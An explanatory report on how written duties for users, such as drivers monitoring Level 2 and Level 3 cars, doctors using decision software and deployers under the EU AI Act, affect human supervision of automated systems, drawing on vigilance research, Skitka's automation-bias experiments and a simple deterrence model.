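# How clear rules about user responsibility change the way people supervise AI

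## What goes wrong when people supervise machines, and what is a clear duty?

A person supervising an automated system watches it work, or checks its output, and steps in when it goes wrong. Pilots supervise autopilots, drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, and radiologists supervise software that reads scans. Recruiters, lawyers and programmers now do the same with AI systems that rank candidates, draft documents or write code. Lawmakers, regulators and manufacturers count on the human as a safeguard, and many of them write down what the user has to do, such as watching the road, taking over when an alarm sounds, or reviewing a recommendation before acting on it.

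Whether a written duty of this kind improves supervision depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether users know the duty, whether they try to meet it, and whether they are able to. Better wording can help users understand what the duty is, but its effect on effort is harder to predict, and it can't increase how long people are able to pay attention.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give that person the means to act. Having a human nearby is not enough. If an organisation skips the last step, the people overseeing the system are responsible for preventing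 harm but lack the power to do so.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people use "accountability", "liability" and "responsibility" interchangeably. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI, acknowledges in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* that the terms are closely related and that their meanings vary between languages and cultures. It ties accountability to the expectation that people can explain their decisions and actions, and liability to adverse legal consequences. It defines responsibility more loosely, as a term that can imply a moral expectation or merely a causal link between an actor and an outcome. A narrower sense is more useful for supervision, in which a person is responsible for a task or an outcome when it is theirs to look after.

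Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with radiologists who use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. Suppose the tool flags nothing, the radiologist signs the report, and the patient turns out to have a haemorrhage. The radiologist was responsible for reading the scan, whatever the software displayed. The radiologist is accountable to the senior colleague who audits diagnoses and can ask why the report went out. Liability arises if the patient sues and a court orders someone to pay damages. The hospital may well be the one that has to pay, and the lawsuit can continue even if the radiologist's explanation satisfies the auditor.

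The radiologist also faces these pressures at different times. Responsibility applies while the radiologist is reading the scan, accountability begins when a colleague reviews the work, and liability may follow years later or never. A legislature that makes manufacturers pay damages instead of doctors changes who is liable, but someone still has to read the scan.

### The four parts of a clear duty

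A duty is clear when users can tell who must act, what they must do, when they must do it, and what happens if they fail. For example, this traffic rule would cover all four: "The person in the driver's seat must take the steering wheel within ten seconds of the takeover request, and commits an offence by failing to do so." (A takeover request is a self-driving car's signal that the driver must take over.) A driver can learn this rule in a minute, and a court can use the car's data log to decide whether the driver followed it.

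The rule "The user remains responsible at all times" specifies who is responsible and, loosely, when, but not what that person must do. Drivers who want to comply cannot tell from it whether they may answer a message, how often to look up, or what to do if the car drifts. The rule takes on a definite meaning only after something has gone wrong, when it is used to settle blame.

Even the first part, the "who", can fail in practice. When Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to an AI hiring system, they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds and found that the two formally designated overseers could each leave the checking to the other. This made it less certain who would check than if only one overseer had been named.

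A precise duty can still leave gaps. A duty to resume control when signalled covers only the failures that set off the signal, so if the car misreads a lane marking and no alarm sounds, a driver can follow the rule perfectly and still crash. A duty to watch the road continuously would close that gap and is just as precise about what the driver must do, but people are bad at watching continuously.

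### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His laboratory work, published from 1948, established that the longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they detect, an effect researchers now call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In one early data set that it redraws, detection fell from about 85% to about 75% within two hours. In two others, it fell from about 70% to just over 50% in the same period. Mackworth also tested remedies. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

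That last result matters for rules because a rule that orders people to stay alert is, among other things, a way of urging them. How far the result applies to rules depends on why detection falls, and researchers disagree about that. Signal detection theory, the standard framework, separates two causes. The first is lost sensitivity, which means the watcher becomes worse at telling a real signal from background noise. Its measure, d′, is the distance between the average impression that a signal makes and the average impression that noise makes, divided by their common standard deviation. The second is a stricter criterion, which means the watcher can still tell the two apart but demands stronger evidence before reporting anything. Detection could also fall simply because people stop looking at the display.

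A penalty for missed events might persuade a reluctant watcher to report more doubtful cases, though it would also produce more false alarms. It could hardly restore a watcher's lost ability to tell signals from non-signals. Studies since 1963 have supported both causes, and Klein and Feltmate do not expect a single explanation to prevail. They report strong support for Craig's account of the reluctance, or stricter criterion, which he based on 30 published studies: people begin a watch expecting too many signals, and respond less as they learn how rare signals are. Someone who supervises a very reliable machine would learn thoroughly that signals are rare. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still list the cause of the decline in detection among the central open questions.

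In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes outside the laboratory, in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They argue that attention may have a biological ceiling, and that motivation has a real but modest effect which cannot reliably overcome it. They acknowledge that the ceiling is a hypothesis, and experienced operators in some settings compensate for part of the loss. Their stronger, practical complaint is that automation tends to leave people the job of waiting for rare failures, which suits human attention worse than almost any other.

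The vigilance decrement can occur without automation, as it did when Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. Complacency occurs only when a machine shares the work. It means checking a system less often than its reliability warrants, and it can set in during the first minute. Someone who rarely checks a nearly perfect system may be using their attention sensibly. We therefore can't attribute one missed fault to complacency unless we know how often the person checked and how often a sensible person would have.

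In automation bias, a person bases a decision on the machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence themselves. This leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in altitude because no warning sounded. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a pilot follows a faulty instruction to shut down an engine although working instruments in view show that the engine is healthy.

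Complacency and automation bias overlap, and in 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an account that explains both through attention. When people have several things to do at once and trust the automation, they shift their attention from the part it handles to the work they still do themselves. They then check the raw information that would expose a fault less often, or look at it without much thought. The result is complacency when they are monitoring a system and automation bias when they are making a decision with an automated aid. The account also explains why conditions matter. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists factors that Parasuraman and Manzey identified, including workload, time pressure, how an organisation distributes accountability, and whether the aid recommends a specific action or only supports the user's analysis.

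Competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias, however. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people with only one task, such as reading a scan for cancer. They also separate a weak form of bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user sees it and defers to the machine anyway. The weak form closely resembles complacency, and a duty to look at the evidence could in principle cure it. Such a duty would not cure the strong form, since the user has already looked.

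Some people make the opposite error. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they reject its advice even where it outperforms them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Good supervision means catching the machine's errors without adding new ones, but any rule that punishes users only for accepting bad advice gives them a reason to override good advice too.

### An experiment with 80 students

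To test whether an aid makes people less watchful, researchers have to give the same events to people with and without it. *Automation*, a report by the psychologist Linda Skitka to the US space agency NASA, describes such a comparison. Eighty students each sat alone at a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The eight trials, each lasting 8 minutes and 20 seconds, included 100 of these events in total.

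Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended the response. Skitka programmed it to be right on 88 events, give no prompt on six and give a wrong directive on six more. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but said the other instruments were always accurate. The correct policy was therefore to follow the instruments whenever they disagreed with the aid.

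Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (about 41%), while unaided students missed 0.18 (about 3%). The scoring was lenient, since any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one aided student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aided group did better overall. The table breaks the averages down; the figures for wrong directives follow from Skitka's totals.

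| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to flag | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong directive from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 (no directive to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, people gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on events where the aid failed. The harm occurs only when the aid fails, which is also the only time anyone needs a supervisor. At these rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people did not become more careful with a worse aid. This calculation also gives every event equal weight, although in an aircraft missing one engine fire matters more than correctly reporting a great many map positions.

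This study makes it unusually easy to separate what the students knew, how hard they tried and what they were able to do. All the aided students correctly recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate, and only three of the 40 described the aid as fully reliable. They reported as much effort as the unaided group. The task was within human ability, because unaided students caught 97% of the same six events. Both groups watched for the same length of time, so time on watch cannot explain the difference between them.

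The aided students also underestimated the machine. On average, they thought it flagged about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so overtrust alone does not easily explain their errors. Skitka's questionnaire asked whether the aid had let participants "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, and those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both kinds. The correlation cannot show which came first, and people who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they did. Still, it suggests that many students treated checking as the machine's job, although their instructions had left it to them.

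Professional pilots have made the same mistake as the students at a desktop simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

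In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they must. A third group was also told that they must, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The "must" group followed 3.31 of six wrong directives, against 3.84 in the "can" group, too small a difference to be reliable. The group that received the explanation followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen nor adding a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

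"You must verify every directive" was a fairly precise duty. It specified who must act, what they must do and when. But it lacked the fourth part, a consequence. The students earned course credit for taking part, and nothing happened to them if they failed to check. The duty also covered only the directives that appeared on the screen, so it could not help with events that the aid never announced. Laws, professional codes and contracts can supply a consequence, and their drafters can extend the duty to cases in which no alarm sounds. Can such a rule change what people do when a plain instruction did not?

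## What do current rules require of drivers, doctors and other users?

Laws can attach consequences to a failure to verify, which Skitka's instruction did not do. Whether that changes behaviour depends first on what the rules require and whom they bind, and many rules described as user duties bind somebody else. UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers. The US test for medical decision software governs how developers design it, and the European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems. The duties of drivers, doctors and recruiters usually come from older, more general law, such as the traffic code or the law of negligence.

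### Level 2 cars: supervise all the time

Engineers grade driving automation in levels. A Level 2 car (partial automation) steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly supervises. A Level 3 car (conditional automation) drives itself within set limits, so the user may look away but must take over when the car signals.

The main international rule for Level 2 is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE hosts the forum of governments that writes such rules, which national authorities use to decide whether a car model may go on sale. According to the regulation's introduction, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor their surroundings and the system's performance.

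The regulation sets out two of the four parts of a clear duty, namely who must act (the driver) and when (all the time). It is less definite about what the driver must do. "Permanently monitor" does not specify how often to check the mirrors, whether looking at the navigation map is a lapse, or how odd a manoeuvre has to be before the driver should intervene. The regulation sets no consequence for failing to monitor, because its drafters did not intend it to set requirements for drivers. A driver who reads a novel at 110 km/h breaks national traffic law, which determines any penalty.

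The regulation is far more exact about how the car must respond to an inattentive driver. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look at the road within five seconds of the driver looking away. If the driver does not look back, the car must add a stronger warning, with sound or vibration, within three more seconds. Within another five seconds, it must prompt the driver to take back control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin stopping no later than ten seconds after the first stronger warning. A driver can therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 180 metres before the first warning and 650 metres before it starts to stop. The car must also warn the driver after five seconds without a hand on the wheel, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

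The regulation's limits do not give the driver permission to look away for five seconds. But even drivers who never read the regulation will encounter the five-second limit, because the car enforces it, while the requirement to "permanently monitor" specifies no time. The car may also count the driver as attentive again after a glance at the road as short as 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must deal with drivers who exploit this by repeatedly glancing up and down, but they may choose how. If the driver's inattention triggers the car's stopping routine more than once, the system must stay disabled until the driver next starts the car.

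The drafters acknowledge that monitoring equipment can detect where a driver's hands and eyes are, but cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. They also predict that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less.

They nevertheless rely on the driver to cover what the car cannot do. A manufacturer may list limits that the system cannot detect, provided it persuades the approval authority that the car stays safe. The car also cannot always follow every country's traffic rules, and the regulation treats the driver's continued involvement as compensating for this. The driver is therefore also responsible for handling failures that set off no alarm, which resemble the unannounced events that Skitka's aided students often missed.

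Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities in free, non-technical materials, and must not describe the car as more automated than it is. These rules are meant to inform users of their duty, but UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads or understands the materials.

Later amendments let the car do more but don't change the driver's responsibility. The first set became binding on 26 September 2025 in the countries that apply the regulation, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2025). It allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to operate without prompting drivers to put their hands on the wheel, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A UN committee adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3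 (June 2026)* (2026). Governments have six months to object to such amendments, so the second set cannot yet be binding.

Under new UN-endorsed rules for assisted driving, a car could overtake on a motorway on its own initiative with the driver's hands off the wheel. On other roads it could still start manoeuvres itself, but the driver's hands would have to be on the wheel. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, objects that the driver stays fully responsible in law for everything the car does. It expects drivers to struggle to monitor the car for long periods and then react in a split second.

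Some governments had doubts too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that Norway's delegate welcomed the better driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version adds permitted uses and does not fix safety defects in the last one. Norway's concern bears directly on clarity, because a driver whose car overtakes on its own, with nobody holding the wheel, could easily conclude that the lighter Level 3 duty applies.

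### Level 3 cars: take over when asked

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record. The cars may drive themselves only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Once the driver has switched the system on, the car must handle every situation, including its own failures.

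For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue a takeover request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car combines a visual signal with sound or vibration, closes any film or game on its built-in screens, and keeps driving. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request began, but after a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

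The driver therefore normally has at least ten seconds to take over, while the car continues to drive. If the driver responds by gripping the wheel, the regulation requires the car to confirm that they are attentive before it hands over control, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

The car must also check that the driver is available to respond to a takeover request. It must issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in any 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds. Up to 45 seconds can therefore pass between the driver's last detectable sign of being awake and the request. At Level 2, the limit for looking away is five seconds, because the driver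 is still doing the driving.

Regulation 157 is also a product rule, and it leaves drivers' conduct to national law. The car's built-in screen turns off when the system requests that the driver take over, but this doesn't affect a phone or a book. The national traffic code determines whether the driver may hold one.

Since 2017, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, reprinted in Haufe's *§§ 1*, has allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls while the car drives itself, provided they stay ready to notice anything that requires them to act. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while not steering. According to a German legal commentary carried by the bookseller Lehmanns, drivers may read or watch a film as long as they can resume driving at once when asked, which would clearly rule out sleeping.

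Section 1b requires drivers to take over without delay when the system requests it, and also when they recognise, or ought to recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The second duty is harder to meet than the first, because drivers may lawfully be absorbed in a film when something goes wrong outside. Other drivers sounding their horns, or an emergency stop on an empty road, would probably be obvious enough. The law gives no rule for less dramatic signs, such as heavier rain, so a court would decide afterwards what a driver should have noticed.

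The German rule also does not specify how long a driver has to take over. Regulation 157 normally makes the car wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts to stop, but section 1b requires the driver to take over without delay. A driver who finishes reading a paragraph and takes the wheel in the ninth second may therefore have broken the law, even though the car has not started to stop. Section 1b sets no penalty of its own, so the consequences depend on Germany's general rules on traffic offences, negligence and compensation.

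The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility more sharply by creating a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits in a position to control the car while an authorised system drives it. The user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. If the user needs to take over, the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, and the user must take control within a set period. The immunity ends when that period does, even if the user has not taken control. The user must be licensed, sober and otherwise fit to drive throughout, because they may have to take over.

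The Act has no equivalent of Germany's "obvious circumstances" rule. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to watch it or the road in case they need to step in immediately, so users have to take over only when the car requests it. This gives users a clearer rule and requires the manufacturer to make sure the car detects its own failures. The Act does not set the takeover period in seconds. Each system's authorisation sets the length, which must give the user enough time to prepare and take control.

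The immunity covers criminal liability for the driving. Compensation falls under a separate 2018 law, which makes the insurer pay the victim first when a car was driving itself. Drivers do not benefit from any of this yet, because the Act, which became law in May 2024, depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver with a car that steers itself still has the ordinary duty to watch the road.

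China is moving in the same direction with a draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the national legislature for a first reading on 25 August 2026. 武 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the draft would make the manufacturer or importer answerable to the authorities for traffic violations that occur while a car's automated driving system is active. The ordinary rules would still hold the driver answerable when a car has only Level 2 assistance or when a more capable car's system is off.

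The dividing line is simple, but much depends on whether the system was active at a given moment. 武 notes that regulators will have to deal with systems that switch themselves off in the instant before a crash. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes the debate as covering crashes too, but the provision concerns violations. A rule about who answers to the traffic police does not by itself settle who compensates an injured pedestrian.

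China's new technical standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, supplies some of what the draft law leaves out. (A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within its set limits.) The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). Level 3 cars will have to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, show clearly whether automated driving is ready, active or off, and carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver ignores a request to take over. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry also plans stronger requirements for user training and information, to prevent misuse. Many people in China need to know the rules, since 70.5% of the new passenger cars sold there in the first half of 2026 had Level 2 systems,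 by the ministry's count.

Beyond these national laws, the UN forum adopted a new global rule on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rule to take effect about a month later, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

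Part of the confusion arises because there are two instruments under two treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to write into its own law, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The other is a UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, of the same type as Regulations 157 and 171. The United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice for it on 30 July, giving governments six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. As of December 2026 it is still a draft.

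Nearly all of its duties fall on manufacturers, who must run audited safety management systems, monitor their cars on the road and store driving data. But a British drafting proposal from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, refers to a "fallback user" to whom some systems can transfer control. National law will still have to settle what the fallback user may do while waiting.

### Doctors: a test for the software and a separate duty of care

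US law on medical software contains a phrase that sounds like an instruction to doctors. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient, from regulation as a medical device. The law firm commentary Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* sets out four criteria the software must meet. Three of them are that it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must display or analyse medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

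Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*), and must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient. A program that recommends an antibiotic would have to let the doctor see why, for example by showing the symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics that led to the choice.

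The test concerns the purpose for which the developer made the product, and it determines whether the developer must meet device requirements before selling it. It does not require doctors to review the basis for a recommendation or forbid them to rely primarily on the software, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread does not violate it. Careful checking by a doctor also cannot make a badly designed product meet the criterion. The test does not cover all medical software. The tool for finding bleeding in head scans, described earlier, fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it counts as a device however well a radiologist could check its work.

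The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, revised its reading of the four criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Its previous guidance, from 2022, had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a regulated device. Officially the FDA still holds that view, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if the software meets the other criteria and only one option is clinically appropriate. It has not explained how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. A single recommendation also leaves the doctor without a list of alternatives, the most convenient prompt to think again.

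The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In 2022 it treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, on supporting a professional. It now considers urgency mainly under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review anything independently. This fits the purpose of the test much better, since a right to inspect the reasoning is little use to someone with thirty seconds to act. The practical effect may be small. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed and that the FDA still hasn't made clear which decisions count as time-critical. Cooley notes that one of the FDA's examples refers to recommendations that need a response within 24 hours. That would cover a large part of hospital medicine.

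The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with a single article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but much more evidence supports the concern, including the work on attention described earlier.

Developers now have more freedom in how they explain a recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked for plain-language information on the software's logic or methods. National Law Review reads the new version as also accepting a description of the general approach. According to the training provider CITI Program, the FDA still recommends that the software or its label describe the intended patients, the data used in development, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. The agency also wants the output to flag missing or unusual inputs.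 This information can help doctors judge a recommendation, but the guidance does not require them to read it.

The doctor's own duty comes from malpractice law, which in the United States is mostly state law. A patient who sues must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. The law is clear about who must act and about the consequence, an award of damages, but not about what the doctor must do with an AI recommendation. The standard of care does not specify how many minutes a review should take, which records to open or whether to write down the reasons for an override. Doctors can be held liable for following bad advice and also for rejecting good advice, and they learn exactly what the standard required only if a case goes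 to court.

A review duty could be much more specific than this. For example, a regulator could let an AI system prescribe skin creams without a doctor's visit and loosen the supervision in stages. A physician would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and check a weekly sample after that.

Such a schedule would make clear who must act and when, and the physician could tell which stage applies by counting patients. But the duty would change with each stage. In the first, the physician could stop a mistaken prescription. In the second, the patient might already be using the cream, so a review could only correct the mistake and help prevent the next one. In the third, a physician might never see most prescriptions.

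If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 cases without an error about one time in twenty. After 500 patients without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Both figures assume that the reviewing physician catches every error, which is uncertain. A physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions in a row might read the 91st less closely. The staged schedule alone would also not specify what the physician has to look at before approving a prescription, or what happens to one who approves without looking.

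### The EU AI Act: duties for organisations

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Its rules on human oversight bind both the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed (Article 14), and the deployer, the organisation that uses it (Article 26).

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. It is unclear how anyone would demonstrate this. A warning on the screen might count, although in Skitka's second experiment, putting the word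 "Verify" beside every directive made no difference.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system according to them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, so an investigator could reconstruct some of what happened.

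When an employer uses software to rank job applicants, the EU AI Act makes the employer responsible for human oversight, and the employer could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The recruiter's own duty comes from the employment contract, internal policy and the software's instructions. Those instructions might require the recruiter to read every rejected application or only to "exercise appropriate judgement", and an applicant has no way of knowing which. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to someone with the authority to overrule the ranking, so appointing a junior employee without that power does not satisfy it. But the Act does not specify how many applications that person must read or how long to spend on them.

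The EU AI Act's most precise oversight rule covers systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical traits. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are important because Gaube and colleagues found that two overseers can each leave the checking to the other. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a mistaken identification could do the most harm in these areas.

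None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has entered into force, as ERTICO reported. It moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, an employer may follow Articles 14 and 26, but no regulator can fine it for ignoring them.

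### The rules side by side

In all these fields, rules are most exact about things a machine or an official can check, such as how many seconds a driver looks away from the road, whether a seat belt is fastened, or how many people must confirm an identification. They are vague where the user has to exercise judgement, although that is the main reason for having a human there. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Where a rule binds a manufacturer or an organisation, the second column also describes what the user is expected to do.

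| Rule and status | Who must do what | When | Consequence of failing | What the user has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, Level 2 cars. In force; second set of amendments pending | Manufacturer must monitor and warn the driver; driver expected to watch the road and the system | All the time; first eyes-on warning within 5 seconds | Warnings, a stop, then lockout; penalties under national law | What adequate watching is, and when to step in |
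| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 cars. In force | Manufacturer must provide takeover requests and availability checks; driver expected to take over | On request; normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | Controlled stop; penalties under national law | Which other activities are lawful |
| Germany, Road Traffic Act, section 1b. In force | Driver must stay ready to perceive and must take over | Without delay, on request or in obvious circumstances | General traffic and civil law | What is "obvious", and how fast is fast enough |
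| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Passed; full implementation planned for late 2027 | User-in-charge must take control | Before the takeover period ends | Loss of immunity from driving offences | Length of the period, until authorities approve a system |
| China, draft traffic law. First reading August 2026 | Manufacturer or importer answers for violations; driver answers at Level 2 or with the system off | While the system is active | Sanctions for the violation | Who answers if the system drops out just before a crash |
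| China, GB 44721-2026. In force from 1 July 2027 | Manufacturer must monitor the driver's ability to take over; Level 3 driver expected to respond | On request | Minimum-risk manoeuvre | What the driver may do while waiting |
| UN draft Regulation 185, automated driving. Due in force at the end of January 2027 | Manufacturer must prove and monitor safety; some systems keep a fallback user | When the system transfers control | For users, national law | What a fallback user may do while waiting |
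| US test for clinical decision support. In force; FDA guidance revised January 2026 | Developer must intend independent review by the professional | At design and sale | Software becomes subject to device regulation | No direct duty on the doctor |
| US malpractice law. In force | Doctor must meet the standard of care | Throughout treatment | Damages, if the lapse caused harm | How much checking is enough |
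| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26. Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider must make oversight possible; deployer must assign capable people | While the system is in use | Fines on the organisation | How closely to check each output |

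## Why might a clear duty make supervision better or worse?

The simplest argument for a clear duty is that it deters lapses, because users know what counts as a lapse and what the penalty is. A clear duty also makes it harder to assume that somebody else is checking. And if it lets people know in advance that they will have to explain a decision, they may think harder about it. But each of these mechanisms can also make supervision worse. A precise rule shows people the least they can do without being penalized, and people who fear blame may protect themselves in ways that don't improve safety.

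### Deterrence and the cost of attention

How much care a penalty produces depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose a user chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking each output, from 0 to 1, and catches a failure with probability e. The machine fails at rate q, and the user pays a penalty L for every failure they miss. Effort costs the user ke²/2, where k reflects how tedious the checking is, and the square makes each extra bit of attention cost more than the last. The user's expected cost per output is then

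q(1 − e)L + ke²/2

At the margin, effort reduces expected penalties by qL and adds ke to the user's burden. The user adds effort until the two are equal, at e = qL/k, or stops at 1 if qL/k exceeds 1.

With a failure rate of 1%, a penalty of 1,000 and k equal to 20, the best effort is 0.5, so the user catches half the failures. If engineers cut the failure rate to 0.1%, the best effort falls to 0.05, and the penalty must rise tenfold to bring it back to 0.5. The last two columns of the table assume that fatigue limits the user's effort to 0.4.

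| Failure rate | Penalty | Best effort | Failures missed per 100,000 outputs | Effort with a limit of 0.4 | Failures missed with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 375 | 0.4 | 900 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.4 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 95 | 0.05 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 | 60 |

Without the limit, a better machine can lead to more missed failures. Cutting the failure rate from 1.5% to 1% raises the number missed from 375 to 500, because users relax by more than the machine improves. At 0.1%, users catch hardly any failures, but they also miss fewer because so few occur.

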